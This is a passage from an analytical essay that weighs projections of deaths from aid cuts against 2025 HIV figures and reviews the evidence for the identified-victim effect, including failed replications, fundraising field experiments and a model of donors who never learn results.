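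The same research group has since projected that, on current trends, aid cuts by all donors will cause 9.4 million deaths by 2030, or 22.6 million if the cuts become severe, according to CIDRAP's *Global aid cuts could lead to 23 million deaths by 2030*. Brown calls the lower figure an unacknowledged retreat from 14 million. That is a bit unfair, because the newer projection assumes a gradual decline in aid, while the earlier one assumed that USAID's funding would disappear. But if the gradual decline is closer to what is happening, people should stop quoting the 14 million as a forecast.

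### What the 2025 figures show

HIV data provide the best early check on the projected deaths. AIDS-related deaths fell to 570,000 in 2025, the lowest in more than 30 years, and the number of people on treatment rose by nearly 3%, according to UNAIDS figures in the Daily Herald. The agency's earlier estimate for 2024, reported in The Independent, was 630,000 deaths.

These numbers don't fit the Lancet projection. HIV accounted for 28% of the deaths that Cavalcanti and colleagues estimate USAID prevented. If it also made up 28% of the 1.8 million deaths they projected for 2025, the cuts would have caused about 490,000 AIDS deaths that year. Only 80,000 people would then have died of AIDS without the cuts, compared with 630,000 the year before. Even with the lowest figure in the study's range for 2025, only about 300,000 would have died without the cuts. The projection was therefore almost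 certainly too high for HIV in the first year, as was any estimate that assumed treatment stopped completely for three months.

Daily Maverick's *UNAids HIV/Aids report calls for 'global solidarity'* (2025) reports that UNAIDS had warned of four million additional AIDS-related deaths by 2029. That would average 800,000 a year, but there was no sign of such an increase in 2025.

But deaths were already expected to fall, so a fall doesn't mean that the cuts killed nobody. The journalist Jennifer Rigby notes that the number of people on treatment normally grows by about 4% a year. With about 32 million people on treatment, one percentage point less growth means that roughly 300,000 fewer people are treated. If one in ten of those who missed treatment died within a year for lack of drugs, there would be 30,000 additional deaths, and the total could still be the lowest in 30 years.

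Some of the harm may also come later. UNAIDS found that countries protected treatment better than prevention, and some cut their funding for condoms by more than 90%. Someone who catches HIV as a result may not fall ill for years. Frontline AIDS's *UNAIDS report raises urgent questions* warns that testing fell sharply too, so the true effect may not be visible yet. The figure of 570,000 is a model's estimate, not a count of death certificates.

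HIV figures can't test most of Nichols's total, because most of the projected deaths are of children, many of them from hunger, pneumonia or malaria. About 4.8 million children under five died worldwide in 2023, so half a million more would be a rise of about a tenth. The Center for Global Development cites reports of rising deaths from malnutrition in northern Nigeria and Somalia, and from malaria in northern Cameroon. These reports support the projections for those places, but nobody can add them up into a world total. The center's *We Don't Know the Impact of Humanitarian Aid Cuts* calls for representative data from humanitarian settings, which researchers still lack.

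Brown found one national count, from Egypt, which recorded 46,365 deaths in May 2025, fewer than in May 2024. He calculates that the Lancet model would predict about 58,000. He admits that this is only one month, and that some USAID money may still have been flowing. Egypt publishes death counts quickly because it has a working system for registering deaths, and a country like that is likely to depend less on foreign clinics than Somalia does.

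### Other people's money

The best argument for the cuts is that, although aid saves lives, losing a dollar of American money does not mean losing a dollar's worth of care. If a donor's gift can cause other funders to move their money elsewhere, its withdrawal can bring some of that money back. On this view, governments that relied on the United States to buy HIV drugs could have paid for more of them all along, but began to do so only when they had to.

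There is good evidence that this happened. International funding for HIV fell by 18% in 2025, but total funding fell by only 6% because countries spent more of their own money, according to The Financial Express' *World risks HIV resurgence as funding falls 18%*. Nigeria's lawmakers added $200 million to the health budget. The State Department told NPR that it had signed 32 agreements to share the cost of health care with other governments. These agreements reduce American health funding for Kenya by 23% and for Nigeria by 22%, far less than the complete loss in the Lancet projection.

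If the agreements hold, deaths after 2026 could be far below the projections, and some countries might even end up with health systems that the next American president can't shut down. But the agreements don't show that the old programmes had to stop before the new ones were ready. Ibrahim Garba needed antibiotics during that gap. Nichols thinks the agreements could do a lot of good, but that the money would have done much more if the government had phased in the change.

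Countries also replaced only part of the lost aid. The Center for Global Development estimates that American health aid to Nigeria may have fallen by about $500 million, in which case the extra $200 million covered about two fifths of the loss. Poorer countries have less to spend. The Bulwark's *Yes, the Cuts to USAID Have Killed* reports that the United States paid for 89% of the AIDS response in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2024. Other rich countries were cutting their aid at the same time.

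Even a government that replaced the money had to find it somewhere. If it paid for HIV drugs by postponing a new water system, the HIV patients lived, but some children may die of diarrhoea as a result. No count of AIDS deaths would include those children, and their parents would have no reason to connect the deaths with a decision in Washington.

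## Laboratory experiments on identified victims

Many readers will feel more for Ibrahim Garba, the eight-year-old Nigerian who died of typhoid, than for the 700,000 people in Nichols's estimate. Since the 1990s, psychologists have run experiments to test whether people also give more to identified victims and, if so, why. The early experiments found large effects, but later, bigger studies have mostly found small effects or none.

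### Four possible causes

Jenni and Loewenstein pointed out that an identified victim usually differs from statistical victims in four ways. She is more vivid. She will certainly die without help, while each statistical victim only might. She is the only person in danger, so helping her saves everyone at risk, while a road-safety programme saves a few of the thousands who die on the roads. And people decide whether to help her after an accident has happened, when it is easier to blame someone for doing nothing.

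To separate these causes, they wrote pairs of scenarios that differed, as far as possible, in only one of the four. In one pair, a traffic programme prevents either 25 of the 50,000 deaths on American roads each year or all 25 deaths at a particular interchange. Of the 127 participants, mostly students, 86 rated the importance of each scenario separately. The table shows how many of them rated the scenarios as each explanation predicts.

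| Possible cause | As predicted | The opposite | Equally important |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vivid description | 8 | 13 | 64 |
| Certain death | 26 | 6 | 54 |
| Share of the group saved | 44 | 13 | 29 |
| Deciding after the harm | 12 | 24 | 50 |

The other 41 people saw the two scenarios of each pair side by side. They still preferred saving 25 out of 25, by 21 to 3, but the preference for preventing certain deaths mostly disappeared. In a second study, with 121 visitors to Pittsburgh's airport, only one of the four causes, the share of the group saved, had any support, and that result fell just short of statistical significance. People cared slightly less about an earthquake victim when they saw the victim's photograph, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

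Jenni and Loewenstein concluded that the share of the group saved might explain the whole effect. That is a strong conclusion to draw from ratings by people who gave no money. They also acknowledged that people may find it easier to believe that a programme will make one interchange safe than that it will save exactly 25 people across the country.

Another question in the second study shows that people's sense of responsibility can be a poor guide to what their decision changed. Some people imagined running a hospital and refusing an expensive treatment that had a 0.1% chance of saving a child with lead poisoning. Others imagined refusing to screen all the local children, when there was a 0.1% chance that any of them would be exposed to a fatal amount of lead. A child then died in both versions, and people felt more responsible for the child in the hospital. Yet refusing the treatment almost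 certainly made no difference, while screening would quite probably have saved the other child.

### A recipient without a name

A name or photograph identifies a victim, but it also reveals something about her, and donors may give more because they like what they learn. In *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, Small and Loewenstein avoided this problem by telling donors only whether the recipient had already been chosen.

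In the first experiment, students received $10 each in tokens, and half of them then drew a card that made them lose it. Those who kept their money could give some of it to one of the losers, known only by a number. Some drew the number before deciding how much to give, and others drew it immediately afterwards. Those who drew it before deciding gave $3.42 on average, compared with $2.12 for those who drew it afterwards. About the same share of each group gave nothing, but 46% of those who drew the number first gave at least half of their money, compared with 19% of the others.

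The second experiment took place at Pittsburgh's airport, in shopping centres and other public places. Researchers paid 234 people $5 to fill in a survey and then handed them a letter from Habitat for Humanity, a charity that builds houses. The letter described four needy families, one of which would get a new house. Half of the letters said the charity had already chosen the family, and the other half said it would choose later. Neither version identified the family. People gave an average of $2.93 when told the charity had already chosen and $2.33 when told it would choose later.

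These experiments are a good test of whether it matters that the victim is already a particular person. The chosen family is like the man in the collapsed mine whose name nobody has worked out yet. In an interview for Social Science Space's *Social Science Bites*, Small called the game with tokens perhaps the cleanest test of the effect, but also the least realistic.

The results are less impressive than the design. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in gifts to the charity, calculated from the published figures, runs from about 2 cents to $1.18, so the true effect could be trivial. The game had only 76 allocations, and the researchers assigned whole groups of students to each version rather than individual students. If the mood in the room affected how much people gave, the game provides less information than 76 independent decisions would.

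Small and Loewenstein suspected that people feel more sympathy for a recipient who has already been chosen, but found no evidence of this. They showed the two letters to 42 other students, who felt about equally sympathetic to the family in both cases. However, these students weren't deciding whether to give money, which may have made them less emotional.

### The appeal for Rokia

*Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2007) describes four of the best-known experiments on the effect. The researchers paid people at or near a university in Pennsylvania five one-dollar bills to complete a survey about technology, then gave each person an envelope and a letter asking for a donation to Save the Children.

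One version of the letter had a photograph of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali who was "desperately poor" and faced severe hunger. It said that any donation would go to her. The other version contained only statistics, for example that food shortages were affecting more than three million children in Malawi.

The first experiment had 121 participants. Half of them first read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to specific victims than to statistics, with the donations for Jessica McClure as an example. The average gifts were:

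| | Statistics | Rokia |
|---|---|---|
| Without the lesson | $1.17 | $2.83 |
| With the lesson | $1.26 | $1.36 |

Without the lesson, people gave more than twice as much to Rokia as to the other appeal. With it, they gave almost equally to the two, but only because they gave Rokia about half as much. The lesson reduced the average gift across the two appeals from $2.00 to $1.31. Small and colleagues point out that a charity may therefore do more good by featuring a single child in its appeals than by persuading donors to be consistent.

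A second experiment tested whether people had taken the lesson as a hint to give Rokia less. All 99 participants read the lesson, but half read a version which said that people react less strongly to statistics, instead of more strongly to specific victims. The wording made no clear difference, and the average gift was between $1.00 and $1.43 in every group.

In the third experiment, some of the 159 participants read both about Rokia and the statistics. They gave $1.43 on average, compared with $2.38 from people who read only about her and $1.14 from people who read only the statistics. Reading about millions of other hungry people may have made people less willing to feed one child because it made helping her seem pointless.

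In the last experiment, 165 participants either did five sums or described their feelings about words such as "baby" before they read the letter. Those who had done the sums gave Rokia $1.19, and those who had described their feelings gave $2.34. Gifts in response to the statistics were about $1.50 after either task. The difference in gifts to Rokia would be a remarkably large effect for such a small task, and many experiments from that period in which a small task was supposed to change people's behaviour have since failed to replicate.

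Small and colleagues explain these results with two kinds of thinking, one quick and one careful. People quickly feel sympathy for a specific child, and careful thought can weaken it, but it cannot create sympathy in response to statistics, which arouse little to begin with.

Their own measurements only weakly support this account. In the first experiment, people's ratings of how upset, sympathetic and touched they felt were not significantly higher for Rokia than for the statistics. Feelings were more closely correlated with gifts among those who read about Rokia without the lesson (0.55) than in the other three groups (0.33 to 0.39). But each group had only about 30 people, and gaps this large often arise by chance in groups that small.

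The two letters also differed in several ways, any of which might have led donors to prefer the first. The first had a picture, a name and a single child whom $5 might help noticeably. It also promised food, schooling and medical care, while the second listed problems in four countries without explaining what a donation would do about them. Although the first letter said that the money would go to Rokia, the donations went to Save the Children, so donors could not know whether their $5 had helped her.

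### One child or eight

In *The “Identified Victim” Effect*, Kogut and Ritov (2005) tested whether it matters that identified victims usually appear alone. They told 247 students in Israel about either one sick child or eight who would die unless someone raised 1.5 million shekels, about $300,000, for a new drug. The sum was the same in both cases. Some students learned nothing else, while others learned the children's ages, their ages and names, or their ages and names with a photograph. The table shows the average number of shekels the students said they would give.

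| What students learned | One child | Eight children |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 47 | 44 |
| Age | 26 | 47 |
| Age and name | 73 | 45 |
| Age, name and photograph | 84 | 43 |

More detail about the children increased the gifts to one child but not to eight. When shown photographs, students offered about half as much to save eight children as to save one, or roughly a fifteenth as much per child.

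Kogut and Ritov argue that people see an individual as a coherent whole and imagine her situation more easily than a group's. In a second study, with 112 students, the single identified child also caused the most distress. Other psychologists have suggested that people avoid thinking about large groups of victims because it would be too upsetting.

Some differences in the table have no obvious explanation. For example, students offered a sick child almost half as much when they were told that the child was two years old. Kogut and Ritov found that this difference was not statistically significant, and it shows how much the average offer from about 30 students can vary by chance. Students could offer any amount, so one or two very generous answers could change the average a lot.

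This experiment also tests something different from the contrast between identified and statistical lives, because every student knew that a particular child was sick in a hospital. The experiment varied how much they knew about the child, whereas Small and Loewenstein varied whether anyone had chosen the recipient.

### How much of the effect survives

In 2016, Lee and Feeley combined 41 results from 22 experiments on the effect and found an average correlation of 0.05 between identifying the victim and helping (cited in Majumder, Tai and colleagues, 2024, *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect*). If gifts have a standard deviation of $2, roughly as in the experiments with Rokia, this correlation means that people give about 20 cents more to an identified victim. The gap in the first of those experiments was $1.66.

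Small studies are likely to exaggerate an effect if journals mainly publish significant results. With 30 people in each group and a standard deviation of about $1.90, a difference between two groups has to be at least about 95 cents to be statistically significant. If the true difference is 20 cents, a study of this size will find a significant result only about 7% of the time, and when it does, the result will nearly always be at least four times too large. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 1,400 people in each group.

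Maier, Wong and Feldman later reanalysed the same 41 results and found moderate evidence that studies finding no effect were missing. After they corrected for this, the average correlation fell to 0.002, which is less than one cent on the same scale. The data were about 15 times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one, so someone who had thought the two equally likely beforehand should be about 94% sure that there is none.

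Their interval for the correlation, 0 to 0.004, looks extremely precise. Even the largest study in the set, with 12,802 participants, could by itself estimate a correlation only to within about 0.017 either way. The interval is so narrow because their method averages over many statistical models and gave most of the weight to those that assume the effect is exactly zero. A reader who finds that assumption implausible would expect a wider range. Still, two of the other large studies also had results close to zero, so the average effect is very unlikely to be nearly as large as the early experiments suggested.

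### The failed replications

Maier and colleagues also tried to replicate the experiments with Rokia and found no sign that people would give more to her. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online database of replications, lists theirs as the only attempt and records it as a failure. Identifying the victim explained about 0% of the variation in gifts, with an interval from 0% to 0.3%, compared with about 6% in the first of the original experiments. Because they found no effect, they could not usefully test whether a lesson removes it.

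In 2019, Majumder and colleagues repeated Kogut and Ritov's second study with 2,003 Americans recruited online, and analyzed the responses of 1,835 of them. Participants read about one sick child or eight, with or without names, ages and photographs. They then imagined that they had just earned $5 and chose how much of it they would give. Some participants were also told the children's nationality, which was either American or Russian.

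| | One child | Eight children |
|---|---|---|
| Unidentified | $2.85 | $2.70 |
| Identified, no nationality | $2.75 | $2.72 |
| Identified as American | $2.94 | $2.80 |
| Identified as Russian | $2.58 | $2.22 |

People offered 10 cents less to the single child when they knew the child's name and face, with a confidence interval from roughly 46 cents less to 26 cents more. This interval rules out an effect as large as the one Kogut and Ritov estimated, which would be more than a dollar on this scale, but not an increase of 20 cents.

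Feldman co-wrote both replications and the reanalysis, so they are not fully independent of one another, but other teams have had similar results. Majumder and colleagues cite three studies by Moche and Västfjäll, with 1,508 people from different countries, in which identifying the victim had no overall effect on any measure. *The elusive power of the individual victim* compared appeals about one victim with appeals about many and also found no difference.

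### Hypothetical money, online samples and changed materials

One possible defence of the original experiments is that the replications used hypothetical donations. Small and colleagues gave people real dollar bills, while Maier and colleagues asked people what they would give. Claiming to be generous costs nothing, and if nearly everyone does so, a real difference may not show up.

The use of imaginary money is a reasonable objection to the replication of the Rokia experiments, which would be worth repeating with real money and a few thousand people. It is a much less convincing objection to the other replication, because Kogut and Ritov found an effect with imaginary money in their first two studies. They found a similar pattern with real money in a third study. But Majumder and colleagues cite later work in Sweden on single victims and groups, in which researchers found some effect on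 what people said they would give and none on what they actually gave. If imaginary money hid the effect, the researchers should have found it in what people actually gave, rather than only in what they said they would give.

Majumder and colleagues mention a related problem with their study. Participants could offer at most $5, and about 36% of those who read about identified American children chose the maximum. Some of them might have offered more to a single identified child if the limit had been higher. Even so, the scale was sensitive enough to show that people gave less to the Russian children, so it should also have shown a large effect of identification.

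People who answer online surveys for money may also respond differently from students, perhaps because they read less carefully or are tired of psychology experiments. But careless readers would probably not have distinguished between American and Russian children. And if the effect appears only among students, it matters little to charities, because most of their donors are not students.

The replications also changed some of the materials. Majumder and colleagues slightly distorted the photographs so that nobody could recognise the children, and replaced the Israeli names with American ones. A distorted face may well arouse less sympathy. But many charities use ordinary photographs of children, and an effect that depends on eight particular portraits would be of little use to them.

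Some psychologists think the effect is real but depends on who is giving and how they feel. Sabato and Kogut (2021), in *Happy to help—if it's not too sad*, found that people in a bad mood gave more to identified victims than to unidentified ones, but people in a good mood did not. *The elusive power of the individual victim* suggests that people who think less analytically may respond more to a single victim. If so, the average effect could be near zero even though it is real for some donors.

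These hypotheses are sensible, but a successful experiment and a failed one always differ in some way, and it is easy to decide afterwards that the difference explains the results. An effect that appears only when participants are in a bad mood needs its own large replication, especially since the original effect also looked convincing in small studies.

Together, the defences allow for a modest effect in some circumstances, but they don't make it likely that people normally give twice as much to an identified victim. Even if the effect is modest, the donations to Jessica McClure's family are not hard to explain, because so many people saw her story on television that even a tiny fraction of them could send a large sum.

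### Feeling more and giving the same

In experiments, identifying a victim changes people's emotions more often than it changes their donations. *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* describes a series of studies in which people saw a picture of a child, a picture with a description, or neither. Identifying the child made people more emotional but not more willing to donate.

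In one of those studies, some participants read a letter from parents to their child who had cancer, while others read a description of the hospital's work. The letter aroused stronger emotions, but the people who read it were less willing to donate. The description may have given its readers a better idea of what the hospital would do with their money.

This undermines the simplest explanation of the effect, that seeing a face arouses sympathy, which leads people to give. The correlation between feelings and gifts in the first Rokia experiment was only moderate, so even a clear increase in sympathy might raise gifts by just a few cents. People can also feel very sad about a child and still keep their $5 because they need it or doubt that it will help. And someone who has just read about a dying child may feel obliged to report being upset.

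The effect on emotions isn't reliable either. Majumder and colleagues asked participants about distress, sympathy and responsibility, and found that names and photographs raised none of them. All three were lower for the Russian children than for the American ones, so nationality seems to have affected participants' feelings more than names and photographs did.

### The number of victims

The number of victims may affect giving separately from whether they are identified. Dickert, Kleber and colleagues (2016) argue in *Mental Imagery, Impact, and Affect* that the two work through different psychological mechanisms. Psychologists use the term "compassion fade" for the idea that people feel and give less as the number of victims grows.

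The evidence for compassion fade is also mixed. Majumder and colleagues list several recent studies that found the opposite. In one, people felt more compassion for eight children than for one, and in another, three adults received more help than a single adult. They describe their list as incomplete, and it may include more failures to find the effect than a random sample of studies would. *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* reports one study that did find compassion fade.

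Giving can also depend on whether people see one appeal or two. Small and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Kogut and Ritov showed people an appeal for one identified child, an appeal for a group, or both. People who saw only the child's appeal gave more than people who saw only the group's. People who saw both gave similar amounts to each, but fewer of them gave anything, and the average gift was lower.

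In both the original Israeli study and its American replication, people offered about the same amount on average whether there was one child to save or eight. This is a milder failing than compassion fade. The Americans offered $2.75 for one identified child and $2.72 for eight, or 34 cents for each of the eight. They may have decided how much they could spare, or how much would seem decent, without considering how many children the money would help.

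## Fundraising experiments and donors who get no feedback

Someone who offers $2.75 to a sick child in an online survey may behave differently when a charity's letter arrives at home. Charities can find out by sending different letters to randomly chosen people on their mailing lists and counting the donations. Donors in these field experiments spend their own money and usually don't know that anyone is comparing the letters.

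### One victim or many in a Danish mailing

Lesner and Rasmussen (2014), in *The identifiable victim effect in charitable giving*, tested a Danish charity's letters on 25,797 of its previous donors. One letter focused on a single identifiable victim and another on a statistical victim. The letter about the identifiable victim did not bring in significantly larger donations.

A difference too small to be statistically significant can still matter to a charity. Suppose a charity sends each of two letters to 12,000 people, 5% reply, and their gifts average $40 with a standard deviation of $40. Each letter raises about $2 per person, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about ±32 cents. This experiment would easily detect a letter that doubled donations, as the appeal for Rokia seemed to do, but it could miss one that raised 10% more. In a mailing to a million people, that 10%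 would be $200,000.

A mailing to thousands of people may also test only one version of each kind of letter. If the letter about one child does better, the reason may be that child's story or photograph rather than her being identified. *Heterogeneity in charitable giving preferences from over 2 million decisions worldwide* describes a game in which researchers varied many features of a choice at once. About 257,000 people in 203 countries made 2.7 million decisions, some with real incentives. The identifiable victim effect and the other main effects varied substantially with the material people saw, and often reversed direction. So if a charity raises more with a story about one child than with statistics, it can't assume that its next story will also raise more.

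Lesner and Rasmussen also looked at what the same people gave to other campaigns, and found some evidence that a letter reduced those gifts. The two kinds of letter did not differ in this respect. Suppose people who get a letter send $20,000 in reply, but give $6,000 less to other appeals that year than similar people who got no letter. The letter has then raised only $14,000. If people mostly move money between appeals, a charity could find a letter that brings in much more without increasing what people give overall.

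### Adding evidence to a story

In an American experiment, the charity Freedom from Hunger sent past donors letters with a story about one person it had helped. Some letters also included scientific evidence that its programme worked. Karlan and Wood (2017), in *The Effect of Effectiveness*, found that adding the evidence changed neither the average likelihood of giving nor the average gift. But people who had given large amounts in the past became more likely to give, and gave more, while those who had given small amounts became less likely to give.

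Opposite responses like these can almost cancel out. Suppose a charity writes to 8,000 people who usually give $20 and 2,000 who usually give $200, and 5% of each group respond to a story. It receives 500 gifts totaling $28,000. If evidence makes the small donors a tenth less likely to give and the large donors a tenth more likely, it receives 470 gifts totaling $29,200. The charity might easily attribute both changes to chance. But it knows what each person gave last time, so it could send the evidence only to the large donors and raise $30,000.

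Karlan and Wood suggest that small and large donors have different motives. Small donors may give for the "warm glow", the economist James Andreoni's term for the pleasure of giving, and analytical information may interfere with it. Large donors may care more about what the money achieves. J-PAL's *Donor Response to Aid Effectiveness in a Direct Mail Fundraising Experiment* connects this with research in which analytical information suppressed emotional impulses to give. That research is weak support because the best-known experiments of this kind, the Rokia experiments, did not replicate.

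Infrequent donors also showed no significant change, and J-PAL suggests that they may have been less likely to read the letters. Researchers can divide donors by gift size, giving frequency, age and many other characteristics. Even if the evidence had no effect on anyone, ten independent comparisons would produce at least one significant result about 40% of the time. The difference between large and small donors is plausible, but it needs to be replicated before charities rely on it.

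Other research also suggests that the best appeal depends on the donor. Czech (2026), in a research note for fundraisers, reports that appeals to abstract principles can do better than concrete stories among people who attach little moral importance to loyalty. Charities rarely know how much a donor values loyalty, unlike the size of the donor's last gift.

### Which findings about giving replicate

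The Dutch sociologist René Bekkers and colleagues reviewed research on giving in *The Science of Philanthropy Cleanup*, a working paper from July 2026. *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate* (Lake, 2026) reports that fewer than 1% of publications in the field are replications, and that about 60% of those replications reached the same conclusion as the original study. The table shows some of the findings.

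| Tactic | Result in replications |
|---|---|
| Asking people directly, especially in person | Raises more |
| Matching donations | Raises more, and more than an equivalent rebate |
| Asking what people would give to one person before asking about the whole group | Raises more |
| Lower overhead costs | Raises more |
| Featuring one named beneficiary | No reliable effect |
| Telling people what most others give | Much weaker effect than in the originals, or none |
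| Publicly recognising donors | No reliable effect, and sometimes lower gifts |
| Thank-you gifts to existing donors | Lower gifts |

Researchers choose which studies to repeat and may prefer famous or surprising ones, so the 60% is not the chance that a typical finding is true. The figure may also depend on which replications reviewers find. *Eight Mechanisms, Seventeen Years Later* (Bekkers, 2024) reported preliminary results from the same project, in which 63% of the replications in journals and books supported the original finding, compared with 47% of unpublished ones. The 2026 paper found no sign of this difference.

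Bekkers and colleagues also used software to check the statistics in published papers. Of the papers it could check, 46% contained at least one error, and in 13% an error changed whether a result was statistically significant. About 70% of these more serious errors favoured the researchers' hypothesis. This could happen without dishonesty, because researchers are likely to recheck their calculations after a disappointing result but may not after the result they hoped for.

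*What Works to Increase Charitable Donations?*, which combines 21 systematic reviews covering 1,339 studies, instead advises charities to emphasise individual beneficiaries. But a review of reviews repeats any bias in the underlying studies. Once researchers corrected the 2016 meta-analysis of identified victims for missing studies, hardly any effect remained. The field experiments and the registered report, which a journal agreed to publish before anyone knew the results, are better evidence here, even though they cover far fewer people.

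### Believing that a charity works

Like a face in the appeal, evidence of what a donation does seems to make little difference to how much people give. A meta-analysis found a correlation of 0.42 between how effective people think a charity is and how much they give. In experiments that varied the information people got about its effectiveness, the correlation was only 0.03.

One reason for the gap may be that giving, or wanting to give, affects people's beliefs. Someone who has supported a charity for years has reason to want to think well of it. People who feel strongly for sick children may give more to a children's hospital and also assume that it does good work. In either case, donors who believe in the charity would give more, but persuading someone to believe in it would not have the same effect.

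Another possibility is that the information didn't change people's beliefs much. In an experiment with two equal groups, a correlation of 0.03 means that their average gifts differ by about 0.06 standard deviations, or 12 cents if the standard deviation is $2. Suppose that people's beliefs really do affect their gifts, and that raising someone's belief by one standard deviation raises the gift by 0.42. The information would then have produced the 0.06 if it had raised beliefs by

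0.06 / 0.42 ≈ 0.14 standard deviations.

A paragraph in a letter could easily have an effect that small, especially on people who already assumed the charity worked. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to measure how much the information changed people's beliefs as well as their gifts.

Donors do respond to some signs of efficiency. *Factors impacting effective altruism* (Chan and Feldman, 2025) repeated four earlier studies with 1,403 Americans. Participants preferred charities that seemed to waste less, by 0.70 standard deviations (interval 0.41 to 0.99), and charities with lower past costs, by 0.59 (0.16 to 1.02). These effects are much larger than most in this field. But neither measure shows how much good the next donation will do, since a charity could waste nothing and still give vitamins to children who don't need them.

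### A model of donors who never learn the result

In *A theory of good intentions*, Niehaus (2020) offers a reason why donors might not want better information. In the model, donors care about what they believe their gifts achieved rather than what they actually achieved. A restaurant customer finds out whether the meal was good, but someone who sponsors a child overseas may never learn whether the child is eating well or attending school.

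The model begins with a donor who makes a decision d, such as whether to give. The decision has a direct value to the donor, u(d), which is negative if it costs money. The donor also gets satisfaction v(d, θ), which depends on θ, the true situation of the person the gift is for. A donor who never learns θ can choose what to believe about it, but can't believe anything that the evidence has ruled out. The donor therefore chooses the most pleasant belief that remains possible, and gets

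u(d) + max v(d, θ),

where the maximum is over every value of θ that is still possible.

Suppose it costs $350 a year to sponsor a child, with a 50% chance that this will keep the child in school and an equal chance that it will make little difference. The donor's satisfaction is worth $500 in the first case and $100 in the second. If the donor will never learn the result, they assume that the sponsorship works and get a net benefit of $500 − $350 = $150. If a truthful report will arrive at the end of the year, the average satisfaction is worth only $300, which is less than the cost, so the donor doesn't give.

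| When the donor learns the truth | What the donor does | Average value to the donor |
|---|---|---|
| Never | Always gives | $150 |
| Afterwards | Never gives | $0 |
| Beforehand | Gives only if it will work | $75 |

The donor wants information before giving only if a report will come later. If no report is coming, learning the truth first lowers the value from $150 to $75. If one is coming anyway, learning the truth first raises the value from $0 to $75, because it lets the donor avoid a disappointment. Niehaus proves more generally that feedback after the gift never benefits such a donor, and that information before the gift is useful only for predicting that feedback.

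The timing also matters to the children. If donors learn beforehand whether a sponsorship would make much difference, they keep as many children in school as they would without any information, and they save $350 whenever it would have made little difference. If they will find out only afterwards, no child gets a sponsor. So forcing charities to report disappointing results could hurt the people they serve, unless donors moved their money to something better.

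### Reports that nobody asks for

In this model, charities that want to raise as much as possible should publish different things depending on their donors' motives. Some donors care about the difference their own gift makes and want to believe that it works, so the charity should not try to change their beliefs. Others care only about how well the child is doing. They would like to think that she is already fine and needs no gift, so the charity should show them hungry children and say little about effectiveness.

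Much real fundraising resembles this. In a survey that Niehaus cites, only 3% of American donors said they had compared the effectiveness of different charities. The Hewlett Foundation, a large American funder, ended a $12 million programme that promoted evidence-based giving after concluding that most donors weren't looking for evidence.

But donors who do care about results might also not look for information about them. If an hour of reading would make a $20 gift 50% more effective, the improvement is worth $10, and many people would rather have the hour. To show that people avoid information because it might disappoint them, researchers have to offer it without requiring time or money. Niehaus cites several laboratory studies in which people preferred not to learn how their choices had affected others. He also cites an experiment in which people who expected feedback made less effort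 to learn beforehand. His model predicts the opposite, so he may have misdescribed the experiment.

The large donors in Karlan and Wood's experiment are harder to reconcile with the model. If they had already believed the best about Freedom from Hunger, evidence that its programme worked should not have made them give more. GiveWell's donors, who gave hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025 on the basis of published estimates, also seem to want information. In preliminary results from Bekkers's project, research on donors' awareness of need replicated less well than research on the efficacy of gifts, which is also hard to square with the model.

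The model also assumes that donors can fool themselves to an implausible degree. They can be certain of a result that has a one in a million chance, as long as nobody has ruled it out. Most people's optimism presumably has limits, and they may become suspicious when a charity never publishes results. Niehaus leaves aside cases in which a charity privately knows its results and decides what to tell donors. In those cases, charities with good results have a reason to publish them, so donors can suspect those that publish nothing.

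I think the model is right about some donors, but its prediction about statistical lives is odd. If feedback only disappoints, people should prefer a vaccination campaign to an equally effective rescue, because they can see a rescue fail but can't identify a child whom the campaign failed to save. Critics of public health fundraising usually worry about the opposite, that donors lose interest because they never see anyone recover. Jessica McClure's donors faced neither problem, because they gave after her rescue and already knew she had survived.

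### A life or €100

In *Eliciting Moral Preferences under Image Concerns* (Bénabou, Falk and colleagues, 2024), about 700 people chose between money for themselves and a €350 donation to a charity in India. They had a precise estimate of the donation's effect. The donation would pay to treat five people with tuberculosis, which the researchers expected to save one life.

If treatment lowers each patient's risk of death by 20 percentage points, treating five patients saves one statistical life, meaning one life on average (5 × 0.2 = 1). If the patients' fates are independent, there is a 33% chance (0.8⁵) that treatment saves none of them. A donor in Niehaus's model could believe that the treatment had saved all five.

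Some participants chose between the donation and €100. Others saw a list of amounts from €0 to €200 and chose between each amount and the donation. The researchers then picked one amount at random and carried out the participant's choice for it. Some participants chose in private, and others knew that people would see and judge their decision. The table shows how many preferred the donation to €100.

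| | Single choice | List of amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Private | 59% | 48% |
| Observed | 63% | 72% |

Bénabou and colleagues had predicted this pattern. On the list, people can look generous by refusing even €200, and they will probably give up less than that because the researchers may pick a smaller amount. This makes refusing attractive when others are watching. In private, people care less about how they look, and those who want to match the most generous participants have to refuse larger amounts, so some stop trying. The evidence for the reversal is not strong, since it was significant only at the 6% to 7% level. The same methods showed no significant difference among 366 other people who chose between money and a university voucher.

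Roughly half to three quarters of people therefore gave up €100 for a stranger they could never identify. This is good evidence that many people care about statistical lives when someone states the result clearly. But the experiment had no identified patient for comparison, so it can't show whether a name would have raised the share. The offer was also unusually good, because €350 per life is roughly a tenth of GiveWell's estimate for its top charities, and participants had to give up less than a third of that €350.

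### What an appeal can truthfully claim

At GiveWell's estimate of $5,500 per life, a $60 gift for mosquito nets should save

60 / 5,500 ≈ 0.011 lives,

or about one life for every 92 such gifts. A charity can truthfully tell a donor that it expects 92 gifts of this size to save about one child. It can't truthfully write "your gift saved a child".

A donor's claim to have saved a life becomes more reasonable as the gift gets larger. If GiveWell's estimate of $5,500 per life is right and the children's fates are independent, a $5,500 gift has about a 37% chance of saving nobody. For a gift of $27,500, which should save five children on average, the chance is below 1%, so the donor can be fairly confident of having saved someone. But if nets really cost five times as much per life as GiveWell thinks, the chance that the larger gift saved nobody rises to about 37%.

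Charities that introduce donors to a particular person have a different problem, because the donor's money may not be what reaches that person. Kiva, an American website, lets people lend as little as $25 to small businesses in poor countries through local lenders. Users choose a borrower after seeing a photograph and description. In 2009 the economist David Roodman pointed out that the local lender had usually paid out the loan before the borrower appeared on the site. Kiva then changed how it described the process.

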